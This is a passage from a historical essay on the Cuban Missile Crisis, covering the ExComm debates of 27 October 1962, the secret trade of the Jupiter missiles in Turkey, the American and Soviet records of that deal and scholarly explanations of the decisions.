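
Kennedy did not think it would be enough. He said the United States would be in an "insupportable position", because any rational man would see the offer as "a very fair trade". He pointed out that his government had wanted to remove the Jupiters the year before because they were militarily useless. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Seventh Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records that he also said that if the missiles in Cuba added 50% to Soviet nuclear strength, trading them for the Jupiters would be a very good bargain. If he bombed Cuba after turning that bargain down, he would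 seem to be going to war to keep "useless missiles in Turkey".

Kennedy's advisers objected to trading the Jupiters because of the effect on NATO and American bases, and did not defend the missiles as weapons. Nitze said removing them would be anathema to the Turks, and expected the Soviets to demand next that all of NATO give up nuclear weapons. Dillon noticed that Khrushchev had complained about American bases in general, and feared for the whole system of bases. Bundy said the allies would think the United States was selling them out for its own safety. He called this view irrational and crazy, but also "a terribly powerful fact".

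Nine days earlier Bundy had doubted that the United States could keep the Turkish base anyway. He told Kennedy that the trade would be different if the missiles had already left Cuba, or if the Turks had agreed that the missiles in Turkey should be removed. So he objected to a trade made under public pressure, before anyone had asked the Turks.

Kennedy wanted to know why nobody had asked the Turks. He said he had been talking about it for a week. Rusk explained that the State Department had consulted its own ambassadors, and Ball said that if they had talked to the Turks, the news would have been all over Western Europe. Bundy said, "We decided not to, Mr. President." The precaution was reasonable at the time, but it meant that the Americans had missed a week in which they could have spoken to the Turks privately. Kennedy wanted to keep the Turks from commenting until he had a policy. Before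 the meeting ended, the Turkish government announced that the Soviet proposal was not conceivable.

Even Stevenson, the main advocate of a concession over the Jupiters, telephoned from New York to advise against treating the broadcast as an alternative to the private letter. Kennedy looked for another reply and briefly suggested asking Khrushchev for guarantees over Berlin, to put some "sand in his gears", but dropped the idea. He settled on a demand that the Soviets stop work on the missile sites before anyone discussed anything else. He expected most countries to support that, whatever they thought of the trade.

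### Two audiences

In the afternoon Kennedy approved a message asking U Thant to find out urgently whether the Soviets would stop work on the bases and make the missiles inoperable. He said he was not yet in a position to trade, though he might be in three or four days, and he did not want anyone to be able to say the United States had refused. Bundy, who was thinking about the allies while Kennedy was thinking about world opinion, answered that there were "two different audiences". He said everyone in the government who dealt with the alliance expected serious damage if the United States even seemed to want the trade.

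Kennedy said that the allies were judging the trade without knowing what would happen if he refused it, not that the alliance mattered less than he had thought. They imagined a longer blockade, while he was thinking about an attack on Cuba within days, after which the Soviets might seize Berlin or strike Turkey. "We all know how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow," he said, adding that the allies would then wish they had accepted the trade.

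This is the best argument anyone made that day about how to rank the aims. If Kennedy was right, refusing the trade would protect the alliance's confidence only until the first bombs fell. Bundy and the others did not really answer it. They could avoid the choice only by getting the missiles out without a public trade or a war, and that depended on whether Khrushchev would still accept the terms he had offered privately.

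Kennedy also set a limit on what he would do for a trade. Bundy suggested that he accept Khrushchev's offer at once by personal telegram if he was sure of it. Kennedy said he did not want to do so over the opposition of Turkey and NATO, and would rather try a total blockade. He wanted the Turks to propose the withdrawal themselves.

Anti-aircraft guns had fired on low-flying American planes that day, and McNamara said this left the full air attack, with an invasion to follow, as the only military option. In his view, the small strike that Kennedy had long liked was no longer possible, which made a failed negotiation more dangerous.

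### The reply

Kennedy said he was sure that Khrushchev would not take the missiles out of Cuba now that he had publicly asked for the Jupiters.

"I don't agree, Mr. President," Thompson said. He thought Khrushchev needed to be able to say that he had saved Cuba and stopped an invasion, and that the promise not to invade would let him say so. Thompson also disliked the trade itself, because he feared that the Soviets would want to match planes with planes and technicians with technicians, and would end up staying in Cuba.

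Robert Kennedy, Bundy and Sorensen took up his point. Sorensen had already argued for trying the private letter for a day or two, since the dispute over Turkey might then never reach NATO. They had two drafts of a letter to Khrushchev, and Robert Kennedy complained that Stevenson's sounded defensive. He preferred simply to tell Khrushchev that the Americans accepted his offer. He asked his brother to let them work it out "without you being able to pick", and the group laughed for a long time.

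The president gave in without being convinced. He predicted that Khrushchev would come back and insist on Turkey, and that the Americans would lose a day while the Soviets made more missiles ready. But he was willing to accept that delay to find out whether Thompson was right.

The letter went to Moscow at 8:05 that evening, and the White House gave it to the press. In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter*, Kennedy (1962) agreed to the offer "as I read your letter", and stated its terms more clearly than Khrushchev had. The Soviets would remove the weapons under United Nations supervision and send no more. In return, once arrangements for checking this were in place, the United States would lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion.

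People later called this the Trollope ploy, after the novelist Anthony Trollope, whose heroines tended to take an ambiguous gesture for a proposal of marriage (Welch and Blight, 1987, *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Welch and Blight also write that Kennedy ignored the public message altogether, which is a little too strong. His reply mentioned it and offered to discuss "other armaments", and a relaxation of tension between the two alliances, after Cuba was settled. He did not name Turkey, but his wording left room to discuss the missiles there later.

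### The lost U-2

Kennedy's advisers had largely agreed on this reply by the time they learned that a U-2 was down. Blight points out that Robert Kennedy's memoir gives the impression that the loss of the plane came first and frightened the advisers into agreeing, but the transcript does not support that.

A Soviet anti-aircraft missile had hit the plane over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. "This is much of an escalation by them, isn't it?" Kennedy said. The attack was also hard to explain because it came a day after Khrushchev's conciliatory letter. Alexis Johnson thought that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might open fire on its own, but that a Russian missile crew would not fire by accident.

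On 23 October the group had planned to respond to this by immediately retaliating against a single site. Kennedy had allowed McNamara to give the order if Kennedy could not be reached, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962). Now McNamara wanted to destroy the site at dawn, Taylor agreed, and McCone wanted to send Khrushchev a violent protest.

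Kennedy objected that destroying one site would leave the next U-2 pilot exposed to all the others. That evening he said he saw no good in starting to "sort of half do it". He decided to send low-flying planes on Sunday without fighter escort, and to consider destroying all the anti-aircraft missile sites on Monday if the Cubans or Soviets fired again and he had no satisfactory answer from Moscow. So he dropped the prepared response the first time it applied. If he had followed it, American aircraft would probably have killed Russians on Sunday morning while Khrushchev was considering his reply.

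Another U-2 nearly caused a disaster that day. Its pilot lost his way near the North Pole and flew more than 300 miles into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and the US Air Force sent two fighters to protect him. Because American forces were on high alert, the American fighters carried nuclear missiles instead of their usual ones, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *"Black Saturday" Threatens a Calamity* recounts. The pilot got back to Alaska. Kennedy decided not to mention the incident unless the Soviets did.

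### While Kennedy was out of the room

Late in the afternoon Kennedy left, and McNamara told the others what would happen if the letter failed. The Cubans and Soviets would keep shooting at American planes, so the United States would have to launch an all-out attack on Cuba within days, almost certainly followed by an invasion. The Soviets would then probably attack the Jupiters in Turkey, and NATO would have to respond, at least by attacking Soviet warships or naval bases in the Black Sea. McNamara called that "damned dangerous". He wanted to disarm the Jupiters and announce it before attacking Cuba, so the Soviets would have less reason to strike Turkey.

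Ball replied that the Soviets would strike somewhere else, such as Berlin, and the United States would have given up its missiles for nothing. Vice President Johnson asked why, if McNamara was willing to give up the Jupiters anyway, they shouldn't trade them and save the lives that would be lost in an invasion. McNamara said he was not against a trade and thought a trade was the realistic solution, but he was planning for the case in which there wasn't one.

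The conversation changed Ball's position. He recalled that a week earlier they had thought giving up the Turkish missiles would be an easy and very advantageous trade. Now Khrushchev had offered that trade, and they were instead discussing an invasion with enormous casualties. Ball wanted to accept the offer and put Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean. Bundy asked what would be left of NATO. Ball answered that "if NATO isn't any better than that, it isn't that good to us".

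McCone also changed his mind, and more abruptly. The day before, he had refused to connect the two sets of missiles, but he was now willing to trade the Turkish ones "right now" without consulting anybody, as long as Kennedy also told Khrushchev that one more shot at an American plane would bring an attack. After McNamara described the war in detail, both men put the allies' feelings below the other two aims.

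Thompson held to his position. He thought the Soviets had increased their demands because they believed the Americans might accept them. The columnist Walter Lippmann had proposed exactly this trade in the *Washington Post* two days before, and the Austrian foreign minister had suggested something similar. Thompson therefore thought that any hint about Turkey would undermine the letter that was about to go out. He wanted to push harder, perhaps by stopping a ship or destroying an anti-aircraft site, although he knew that this would kill Russians. He was right that the group could not easily bargain for both settlements at once, but his proposal was riskier than he seems to have recognized, given how little anyone knew about why the Soviets had fired.

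When Kennedy came back, Bundy told him there was a substantial difference of opinion and asked Thompson to describe it. Ball, McCone and McNamara were apparently out of the room drafting messages, so Kennedy heard first from Thompson, the man most opposed to a trade. Kennedy agreed to keep trying Thompson's way, but said that if they invaded Cuba when they could have got the missiles out by a deal over Turkey, "I don't see how we'll have a very good war."

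### What the group agreed and did not know

They met for the last time at nine. Kennedy called up 24 air reserve squadrons, about 14,000 people, partly for a possible invasion and partly to put pressure on Khrushchev. The next steps might be to ban oil and requisition merchant ships. A Soviet tanker, the *Groznyy*, was heading for the blockade line, and they put off deciding what to do about it until Sunday. They never had to decide, because the tanker reached the line before dawn and stopped, according to the Navy Department Library.

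The longest discussion was about what to tell NATO on Sunday morning. McNamara wanted the group to decide first whether Cuba would be easier to settle with or without the Jupiters in Turkey. Robert Kennedy asked them to wait. If the Soviets learned that the Americans might deal over Turkey, he said, they would push for that and then for Italy. He proposed to tell the allies only what had happened, and to ask them about a trade on Monday if Khrushchev refused the letter. If the allies wanted to hold fast, he said, "on Tuesday we go in". The president accepted the delay. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows that the American ambassador to NATO would not raise the withdrawal of the Jupiters. The ambassador in Ankara would not raise it with the Turks either.

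The group had therefore agreed to offer Khrushchev a promise not to invade, to build up pressure, and to keep the trade as an option for later. Blight believes that Kennedy went to bed knowing he would trade the missiles or tighten the blockade, but would not go to war. The tape supports the view that he would have traded. It is less clear that he had ruled out force, because he had just been discussing a Monday attack on every anti-aircraft missile site in Cuba.

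Most of what the group decided about Turkey was already out of date, because Robert Kennedy had seen Dobrynin before the nine o'clock meeting and privately assured him about the Jupiters. Khrushchev mentioned this assurance the next day in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). Blight names Rusk, McNamara, Bundy, Sorensen and Thompson as the advisers who probably knew of the visit, and Gilpatric knew too. The others, Johnson, Taylor, McCone and Dillon, listened to Robert Kennedy argue that nobody should mention Turkey and had no way of knowing that he had just done so.

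As the meeting broke up, McNamara said they needed to prepare a government for Cuba and a plan for responding to the Soviets in Europe. Somebody suggested making Robert Kennedy mayor of Havana.

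## What American and Soviet records reveal about the secret trade

Before the last ExComm meeting of 27 October, Kennedy took a small group of advisers aside to settle what his brother should tell the Soviet ambassador. Nobody recorded the conversation, so historians know about it only from the participants, who had all agreed to keep their most important decision secret.

### The meeting in the Oval Office

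The National Security Archive has published the main accounts of that evening side by side. In his 1988 memoirs, Bundy listed nine people in the room: the president, Robert Kennedy, Rusk, McNamara, Ball, Gilpatric, Thompson, Sorensen and himself. Sorensen remembered six and Rusk five. Bundy's list is probably the most accurate, since people are more likely to forget someone who was in a room than to add someone who wasn't there.

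Bundy, Sorensen and Rusk all credited Rusk with the idea. Rusk recalled saying that the Jupiters were coming out of Turkey in any event, so the Americans should tell the Russians and stop "this irrelevant question" from complicating a settlement over Cuba. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) traces the suggestion to an earlier cable from Raymond Hare, the ambassador in Turkey. The United States would let Khrushchev know, without negotiating over the Jupiters, that they would be gone some months later, while the Soviet missiles had to leave Cuba immediately.

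Bundy had opposed a public trade all day, but he and the others supported Rusk's proposal at once, because a private assurance let Kennedy give up the missiles without the allies knowing. The group also knew that some of their own colleagues would consider even this a betrayal of an ally, so they agreed to tell nobody outside the room. Robert Kennedy was to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet reference to the assurance would make it "null and void".

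### What Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin

Robert Kennedy telephoned Dobrynin at about a quarter past seven, and they met alone at the Justice Department half an hour later. Dobrynin cabled his report to Moscow that night.

By Dobrynin's account, Robert Kennedy began with the U-2. He said the generals wanted to return fire, which could start a chain reaction. Dobrynin asked what right American planes had to fly over Cuba. Robert Kennedy cited a resolution of the OAS, and Dobrynin replied that it violated the United Nations Charter, as an attorney general ought to know. Robert Kennedy dropped the argument because time was short. He said that if the Americans bombed the missile bases, the Soviets would undoubtedly respond somewhere in Europe, and millions of Americans and Russians would die.

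He then went through the settlement in the president's letter, and Dobrynin asked, "And what about Turkey?"

Robert Kennedy answered that if Turkey was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty, but that discussing it publicly would be hard. The NATO Council had formally decided to put the missiles in Turkey, he said, and if the president now announced their removal on his own, he would "seriously tear apart NATO". The president needed four or five months to get them out. Robert Kennedy asked for Khrushchev's answer on Sunday and gave Dobrynin the number of a direct line to the White House. Dobrynin wrote that he had never seen Robert Kennedy so upset.

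Robert Kennedy's account differs considerably from Dobrynin's. In *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy wrote that he had told the ambassador there could be "no quid pro quo" and that the Jupiters were a matter for NATO. A further sentence in the typescript, crossed out by hand, said that, on Rusk's instructions, he had mentioned a period of four or five months and expressed confidence that these matters could be resolved satisfactorily. The memorandum also made the promise not to invade depend on Castro's ending subversion elsewhere in Latin America, a condition missing from Dobrynin's cable.

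Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, came out in 1969, the year after his assassination. In it he again refuses a quid pro quo, but adds that the American missiles in Turkey would be gone within a short time after the crisis. Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted twenty years later that he had cut a "very explicit" statement that the missiles were part of the deal. Bundy's and Rusk's accounts fall somewhere between the published version and the one Sorensen cut.

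| Account | Was it a bargain? | Deadline | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobrynin's cable, 27 October 1962 | The president would agree to remove the missiles if Khrushchev accepted the rest | An answer on Sunday if possible; "a request, and not an ultimatum" | The president could say nothing in public; only two or three others knew |
| Robert Kennedy's memorandum, 30 October 1962 | No deal; a matter for NATO | A commitment by the next day, or the Americans would remove the bases | No demand mentioned |
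| Robert Kennedy's memoir, 1969 | No quid pro quo, but the missiles would soon be gone | An answer the next day | No demand mentioned |
| Bundy, 1988 | No bargain, but a private assurance | None given | Any Soviet mention would cancel the assurance |
| Sorensen, 1989 | Part of the deal | None given | Secret even from most American officials |
| Rusk, 1990 | Information, not a public pledge | Time was running out | To be passed on orally |

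Dobrynin's cable is the best evidence for the wording of the offer. He wrote it the same night for superiors who needed to know exactly what was on offer. Robert Kennedy dated his memorandum three days later, when he was trying to keep the promise out of the written record. The deleted sentence shows that Kennedy had given Dobrynin a timetable, which makes little sense if he had only referred the matter to NATO.

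The dispute over whether this was a trade is partly about words. The American Interest maintains that it was not quite one, because the United States was announcing something it meant to do anyway. But Kennedy had also wanted the Jupiters out in August, and nothing had happened. Khrushchev now got a date for their removal, on the condition that he took his own missiles out first. Robert Kennedy made the promise in return for the Soviet withdrawal but denied that it was an exchange. Bernstein, who worked without the Soviet papers, called it a "hedged promise", which still seems about right.

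Robert Kennedy and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, agreed more closely on the deadline than their language suggests. Both wrote that Washington wanted an answer the next day and that this was not an ultimatum. But Kennedy also wrote in his memorandum that the Americans would have to make certain decisions within 12 or possibly 24 hours, and would remove the bases if the Soviets did not.

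Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, whose comments the National Security Archive prints with the cable, find this an odd way to threaten someone. In their view, Robert Kennedy made an attack on Cuba less believable by telling Dobrynin that the Soviets would hit back in Europe, since this showed that the United States had a strong reason not to attack. They think he was asking for help to avoid a war that neither side wanted. The American Interest treats the warning of war as the main message and the Jupiters as a lesser one. These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the warning could work if Khrushchev believed that the Americans might lose control of events, even if he doubted that they were confident of winning.

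Khrushchev may have read more into Robert Kennedy's words than Kennedy meant. In his memoirs, Khrushchev recalled a warning that the American military might overthrow the president and seize power. Dobrynin's cable doesn't mention a coup, only a remark that some generals, and not only generals, were "itching for a fight". Rusk thought Khrushchev had either misunderstood this remark or deliberately misused it.

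### A fallback through the United Nations

Kennedy seems to have prepared for Khrushchev to refuse. The Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made ’62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says* reports that a letter from Rusk, read out at a meeting of historians and former officials in Florida in March 1987, astonished Kennedy's former advisers. Rusk wrote that Kennedy had told him to telephone Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, and dictate a statement in which U Thant would propose that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey and the Soviets remove theirs from Cuba. Cordier was to give U Thant the statement "only after a further signal from us". Khrushchev gave way the next day, so Washington never sent the signal.

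If Kennedy had used the plan, he would have publicly accepted the United Nations' proposal instead of Khrushchev's. This was a different trade from the one his brother had just offered in secret, and it would have exposed him to all the damage in NATO that Bundy feared.

Only Kennedy, Rusk and Cordier had known of it, and Cordier had died in 1975, so the story depends on Rusk's memory after 25 years. It does fit Kennedy's suggestion on 21 October that such a proposal might come from the United Nations.

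It is harder to say whether Kennedy would have sent the signal. Rusk wrote that Kennedy would not have let the Jupiters become an obstacle. But he also told the newspaper that the plan was one of several options, that Kennedy might not have used it immediately, and that a tighter blockade was another way to gain time. Bernstein said that if this was Kennedy's strategy, Kennedy was more afraid of war than some admirers had argued and more flexible than some critics had thought.

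The main evidence against it is Kennedy's taped remark to the heads of the navy and the Marines on 29 October: "We had decided Saturday night to begin this air strike on Tuesday." He thought this might have helped to persuade the Russians. The American Interest takes the remark as a sign that the threat was not a bluff.

Kennedy had good reason to sound resolute, because he was talking to two officers who had wanted an attack, the day after he had settled without one. On Saturday night the ExComm had discussed only conditional attacks, and the talk of going in on Tuesday came from his brother Robert. Kennedy had also argued all day that he could not go to war over useless missiles. He would probably have tried to negotiate through U Thant before ordering an air attack, though losing a second plane on Sunday might have changed his mind.

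### Refusing to write it down

Khrushchev wanted the promise about the bases in Turkey in writing. On 28 October, while Moscow radio was announcing the withdrawal, he also sent President Kennedy a private letter. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (Kornbluh, 2022) quotes him as saying that he understood "the delicacy involved" in openly considering the bases. Dobrynin took the letter on 29 October to Robert Kennedy, who consulted Rusk and Thompson and gave it back the next afternoon.

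Both men wrote reports of that second conversation, and the reports conflict in the same way as before. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, told Moscow that Robert Kennedy had twice confirmed an "understanding" on the Jupiters and had asked him not to mention any connection with Cuba. By Dobrynin's account, Kennedy could offer only his word as a guarantee, but pointed out that the president had kept an oral promise to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand. Kennedy also said that nobody could know when letters might surface, and that this one could do "irreparable harm to my political career in the future".

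Robert Kennedy's version is in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962). He wrote that he had called the letter misleading, since there could never be a deal over the Turkish bases, and that Dobrynin had said he understood there was no arrangement. When Dobrynin assured him that the Soviets would never publish the correspondence, Kennedy replied that they had also said they would never put missiles in Cuba. Yet he again recorded telling Dobrynin that he expected to work the matter out with NATO within four or five months. He or somebody else struck that number out of one memorandum, but it remained in the other, dated the same day.

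Dobrynin decided to take the letter back before he had instructions, because he reasoned that a refusal would only weaken the oral promise. This left Khrushchev without the only evidence he could have used to hold Kennedy to the promise, while Kennedy could watch the Soviet missiles leave Cuba by ship. The arrangement therefore worked only because the Soviets trusted the Kennedys more than the Kennedys trusted them.

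### How the secret held

Kennedy began denying the trade on 28 October, when he telephoned the former presidents Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover and told them there had been no deal. He also helped to damage Stevenson, who had openly recommended one. In December the *Saturday Evening Post* published an article by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett in which an "unadmiring official" complained that "Adlai wanted a Munich". According to Portside's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), letters between Alsop and his editor indicate that the official was Kennedy, who had pencilled the line into the manuscript. Alsop gave him the pages as a Christmas present, and later wrote that they had "long since been reduced to ashes".

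Officials who had to carry out the promise did not know it had been made. McNamara put John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, in charge of removing the Jupiters and told him not to ask why, because "I'm not going to tell you." The Joint Chiefs told senior commanders that the government was giving "serious consideration" to a withdrawal Kennedy had already decided on. General Norstad objected that the withdrawal would weaken the alliance's nuclear strength. The National Security Archive (2023) describes these exchanges and the bargaining with the allies that followed.

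The Americans told Italy and Turkey that they were replacing the Jupiters with Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean to modernise NATO's nuclear forces. Robert Kennedy had promised Dobrynin nothing about Italy, but a withdrawal from Turkey alone would have looked too much like part of a deal over Cuba. To keep the deal secret, the United States therefore removed thirty missiles from Italy as well as the fifteen it had agreed to remove from Turkey.

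Italy agreed fairly quickly in January 1963, although its defence minister, Giulio Andreotti, called the change a "graphic step backward" for his country. Turkey took longer. Its foreign minister accepted the withdrawal that month, but its generals made the final decision, and they wanted Turkish crews on the submarines. Washington refused. In March McNamara sent General Robert Wood to Ankara, where he promised more military aid, reversing cuts the Americans had planned. The United States was also to deliver nuclear-capable fighter-bombers early and send a Polaris submarine to visit, so that people could see the protection they were getting. The *Sam Houston* anchored at Izmir on 14 April, and work to dismantle the missiles began the next day.

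The air force named the operation Pot Pie and had orders to leave the missiles "unidentifiable". The State Department asked its embassies not to help photographers, but also not to stop anyone from photographing the trucks, because too much mystery would attract attention. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, almost six months after Robert Kennedy had promised that the missiles would be gone in four or five. The historian Philip Nash calls the exchange the first agreement of the nuclear arms race under which both sides dismantled weapons that were ready for use.

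Kennedy and his advisers had feared that the allies would lose confidence if they saw a trade. Because the allies saw only modernisation, nobody can say how much damage an open trade would have done. The Turks somehow found out about the trade. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, prime minister during the crisis, told parliament that his government had learned of an American deal with the Soviet Union. Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department specialist, told the Los Angeles Times that Turkey and other NATO governments had not greatly valued the ageing missiles. But the generals' bargaining in early 1963 suggests that some Turks valued them highly.

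American scholars worked out the secret trade slowly. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, inferred a bargain in 1971 from Robert Kennedy's memoir. Bundy and Rusk kept insisting that Kennedy had given only an informal assurance, and Bundy later defended the denials as usually true "in the narrowest sense". At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, Dobrynin complained that the memoir was less explicit than the actual conversation, and Sorensen admitted that this was because of his editing.

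The CWIHP Bulletin, the journal of the Cold War International History Project, then printed translations of Soviet Foreign Ministry papers on the crisis, including cables. Soviet and Russian authorities had declassified most of the papers in that issue in 1991 and 1992 and given them to a Japanese television company, and the American scholar Philip Brenner passed copies to researchers in Washington. Nothing released in 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the account of the trade. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis Project Postings* list nothing on the Jupiters after April 2023. According to JFK Facts, the dossier that the Russian ambassador gave an American congresswoman in October 2025 contains papers about President Kennedy's assassination.

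For more than two decades, officials and scholars drew lessons from a settlement whose terms they did not fully know. A Pentagon study made soon after the crisis reached the wrong conclusions for that reason, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022). An essay in another issue of the CWIHP Bulletin (2024) links the supposed lessons of the crisis to the "calibrated" escalation of the Vietnam War. Someone who believed that Khrushchev had backed down under pressure in return for a vague promise about Cuba would naturally overestimate what pressure could do.

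### How Khrushchev changed his aims

Khrushchev's original plan depended on finishing the missile bases before the Americans noticed them. Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink* describes how General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, flew over Cuba in July 1962 and saw few roads, little forest and not enough palm trees to hide the missiles. The leadership in Moscow remained hopeful. Kennedy already had photographs of the bases when he met Gromyko in October, but according to the commentary in *Russian Foreign Ministry*, Gromyko reported after the meeting that the situation over Cuba was in general "completely satisfactory".

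The CWIHP Bulletin also printed translations of notes that Vladimir Malin, a party official, took at meetings of the Presidium, the small group that governed the Soviet Union. On 22 October, as the group waited for Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev told his colleagues that he had wanted to deter an attack on Cuba, not start a war. He now feared that the Americans would attack, the Soviets would respond, and a big war would follow.

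By 25 October, Khrushchev was ready to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. He could present that as a success, because protecting Cuba had been one of his reasons for sending them. On the 27th, he thought an American attack was less likely because none had come yet, and he also demanded the removal of the American bases in Turkey. If he got that too, he said, the Soviet Union would win.

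The Americans misread this change. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the CIA thought colleagues were pressing Khrushchev to defy Washington. But Malin's notes show that Khrushchev himself asked for more because he felt safer.

Khrushchev may also have had a hint that he could get more. On 23 October two American journalists, Frank Holeman and Charles Bartlett, met Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer in Washington, at Robert Kennedy's request. The American Interest reports that, by Bolshakov's account, both suggested a trade involving the Jupiters. The president had apparently not authorised this, and Robert Kennedy did not mention it when he described the day's contacts to him that evening. Walter Lippmann then publicly suggested the same trade in his column. If these hints encouraged Khrushchev, Thompson's explanation for the higher Soviet demands was right.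 Robert Kennedy may have supplied the first hint, although he warned the ExComm that night against any hint about Turkey.

Khrushchev's confidence lasted about a day. The Americans were visibly preparing for war, and Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission. Another U-2 had flown into Soviet airspace near Alaska. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the Soviets could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". Castro had written to Khrushchev urging a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba. On 30 October Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that "this time we really were on the verge of war".

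The order of events in Moscow casts doubt on Kornbluh's view that Robert Kennedy's offer resolved the crisis. According to The American Interest, Khrushchev had already told the Presidium on 28 October that he meant to give in before Dobrynin's cable reporting the offer arrived. The cable strengthened his decision and made him hurry, chiefly because of its warning that little time was left. He was prepared to withdraw the missiles in return for the American promise not to invade Cuba.

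Thompson had predicted that, while Kennedy had been sure that Khrushchev would insist on the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey. The offer may still have been useful, because Khrushchev had changed his terms twice in three days and a promise about the Jupiters gave him less reason to do so again. He also cared enough about the promise to try to get it in writing. But he probably did not need it to end the crisis that Sunday, although Kennedy had good reason to think he might. In his memoirs, Khrushchev called the pledge "symbolic" because the missiles were obsolete.

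Castro had no part in the negotiations and reacted with what he called "a great indignation". Khrushchev had sent the missiles partly to protect Cuba, but he withdrew them without consulting its government, much as Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey without consulting the Turkish government.

### What the Americans did not know

The Soviet Union had more than 40,000 troops in Cuba, roughly four times the American intelligence estimate. American intelligence never detected the warheads for the missiles or for the nearly one hundred short-range weapons meant for use against a landing. The first warheads arrived on 4 October and the last left on 1 December, so the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* describes the crisis as lasting 59 days.

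This makes some of the arguments for the blockade look weaker. On 20 October Ball had hoped that there were no warheads in Cuba yet and that the navy could keep them out, but warheads had already been there for more than two weeks. The blockade did keep out the longer-range missiles. It also gave Khrushchev time to change his mind, a more valuable benefit that hardly anyone had confidently predicted. Between the speech and the settlement he went from defending his deployment to offering to exchange it for a pledge, tried for more, and then gave that up. An American air strike on 20 or 21 October would have come before he had begun to look for a way out.

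The records make the case against the air strike much stronger. General Sweeney had expected the strike to miss some of the launchers, and their crews had warheads on the island. McNamara's estimate of several thousand Russian dead from the Chiefs' larger strike assumed a much smaller garrison than was there, so it may have been too low. The planners also thought an invasion would almost inevitably follow a strike, and the Marines would have faced more nuclear weapons than anyone in Washington knew were there.

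On the night of 22 October, Moscow ordered the Soviet commander in Cuba to resist an attack without nuclear weapons, and on the 27th it repeated that he needed permission to use them. The officer in charge of the warheads later said that "only madmen" could start a war with such weapons. This makes nuclear use less likely than one would infer from the number of warheads alone. But restraint depended on officers obeying orders under bombardment, with poor communications to Moscow, and Soviet officers had just fired on the U-2 without permission.

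The Soviet records partly support LeMay's view that Khrushchev would back down when he faced strength. Fear of an American attack moved Khrushchev more than the blockade did, and the blockade would have frightened him much less without the bombers waiting in Florida. But LeMay was predicting how Khrushchev would react after the Americans had attacked his troops. When Khrushchev gave way on 28 October, he had lost nobody to American bombs and could tell his colleagues that he had saved Cuba.

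## How scholars explain the changes of option and aim

Scholars agree that Kennedy's government leaned towards bombing on 16 October and had made a bargain by the 28th, but they disagree about what changed in between. Some think the leaders' aims changed as they argued. Others think the leaders wanted the missiles out of Cuba throughout, and only had to find out what they would have to give up to achieve this. A more sceptical view is that Kennedy made the main choices himself and used the meetings to persuade his advisers.

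### Objections that became aims

The political scientist Paul Anderson made the best case that the aims changed in *Decision Making by Objection and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1983). He tested the textbook account of decision-making, in which people start with a goal, compare the alternatives side by side, and choose the one that serves the goal best. To see whether the ExComm worked this way, he searched its minutes for the choices the group made and the goals its members named.

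He found that most of the choices were yes-or-no. The group took up one course of action, accepted or rejected it, and moved on to another that did not compete with it. During the argument, members also discovered goals they had not stated at the start. They cared more about avoiding failure than achieving success.

Anderson called this process decision making by objection. Somebody proposes an action and gives a reason for it. The group adopts the proposal if the others agree and drops it if nobody takes it up. But somebody may object that the action would cause some harm. The objection persuades the listeners only if they care about that harm, so they learn something about what they want. The next proposal then has to remove the missiles and avoid that harm as well.

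The second week of the crisis fits this description well. The advisers asked whether to stop an East German passenger ship on 25 October, whether to ban oil on the 26th, and whether to bomb an anti-aircraft site on the 27th. None of these was an alternative to the others. The fear of failure is also evident. On 18 October Kennedy called a nuclear exchange "the final failure", and all four advantages McNamara claimed for the blockade on the 20th were harms it would avoid or limits it would stay within.

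The choice of the blockade fits less well. On 19 October two groups of advisers wrote rival plans, which is close to the textbook picture. By that evening, though, many of the advisers had begun to treat the strike as a possible step after the blockade.

Robert Kennedy is the best test of whether objections produced new aims. On 16 October he wondered aloud about inventing a pretext for war, and on the 18th he warmly supported Ball's objection to a surprise attack. Between those dates he had learned nothing about the missiles that made surprise more shameful, so he seems to have acquired the aim of avoiding a surprise attack during the argument. But in his memoir he recalled thinking on the first day that he now knew how Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, had felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor. If that is true, Ball gave him an argument for something he already felt. The memoir is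 unreliable, but nobody can rule this out. The same doubt affects most of Anderson's examples, because a person may have held an aim long before first mentioning it.

Elizabeth Cohn raised a different objection in her chapter of *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* (Nathan, 1992). She argued that Anderson relied only on the ExComm's minutes and therefore assumed that the president decided after the group had weighed the options and made a recommendation. Minutes can show how the group argued, but not that its arguments influenced Kennedy, who also talked to his brother and Sorensen with nobody taking notes.

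### What the talk left out

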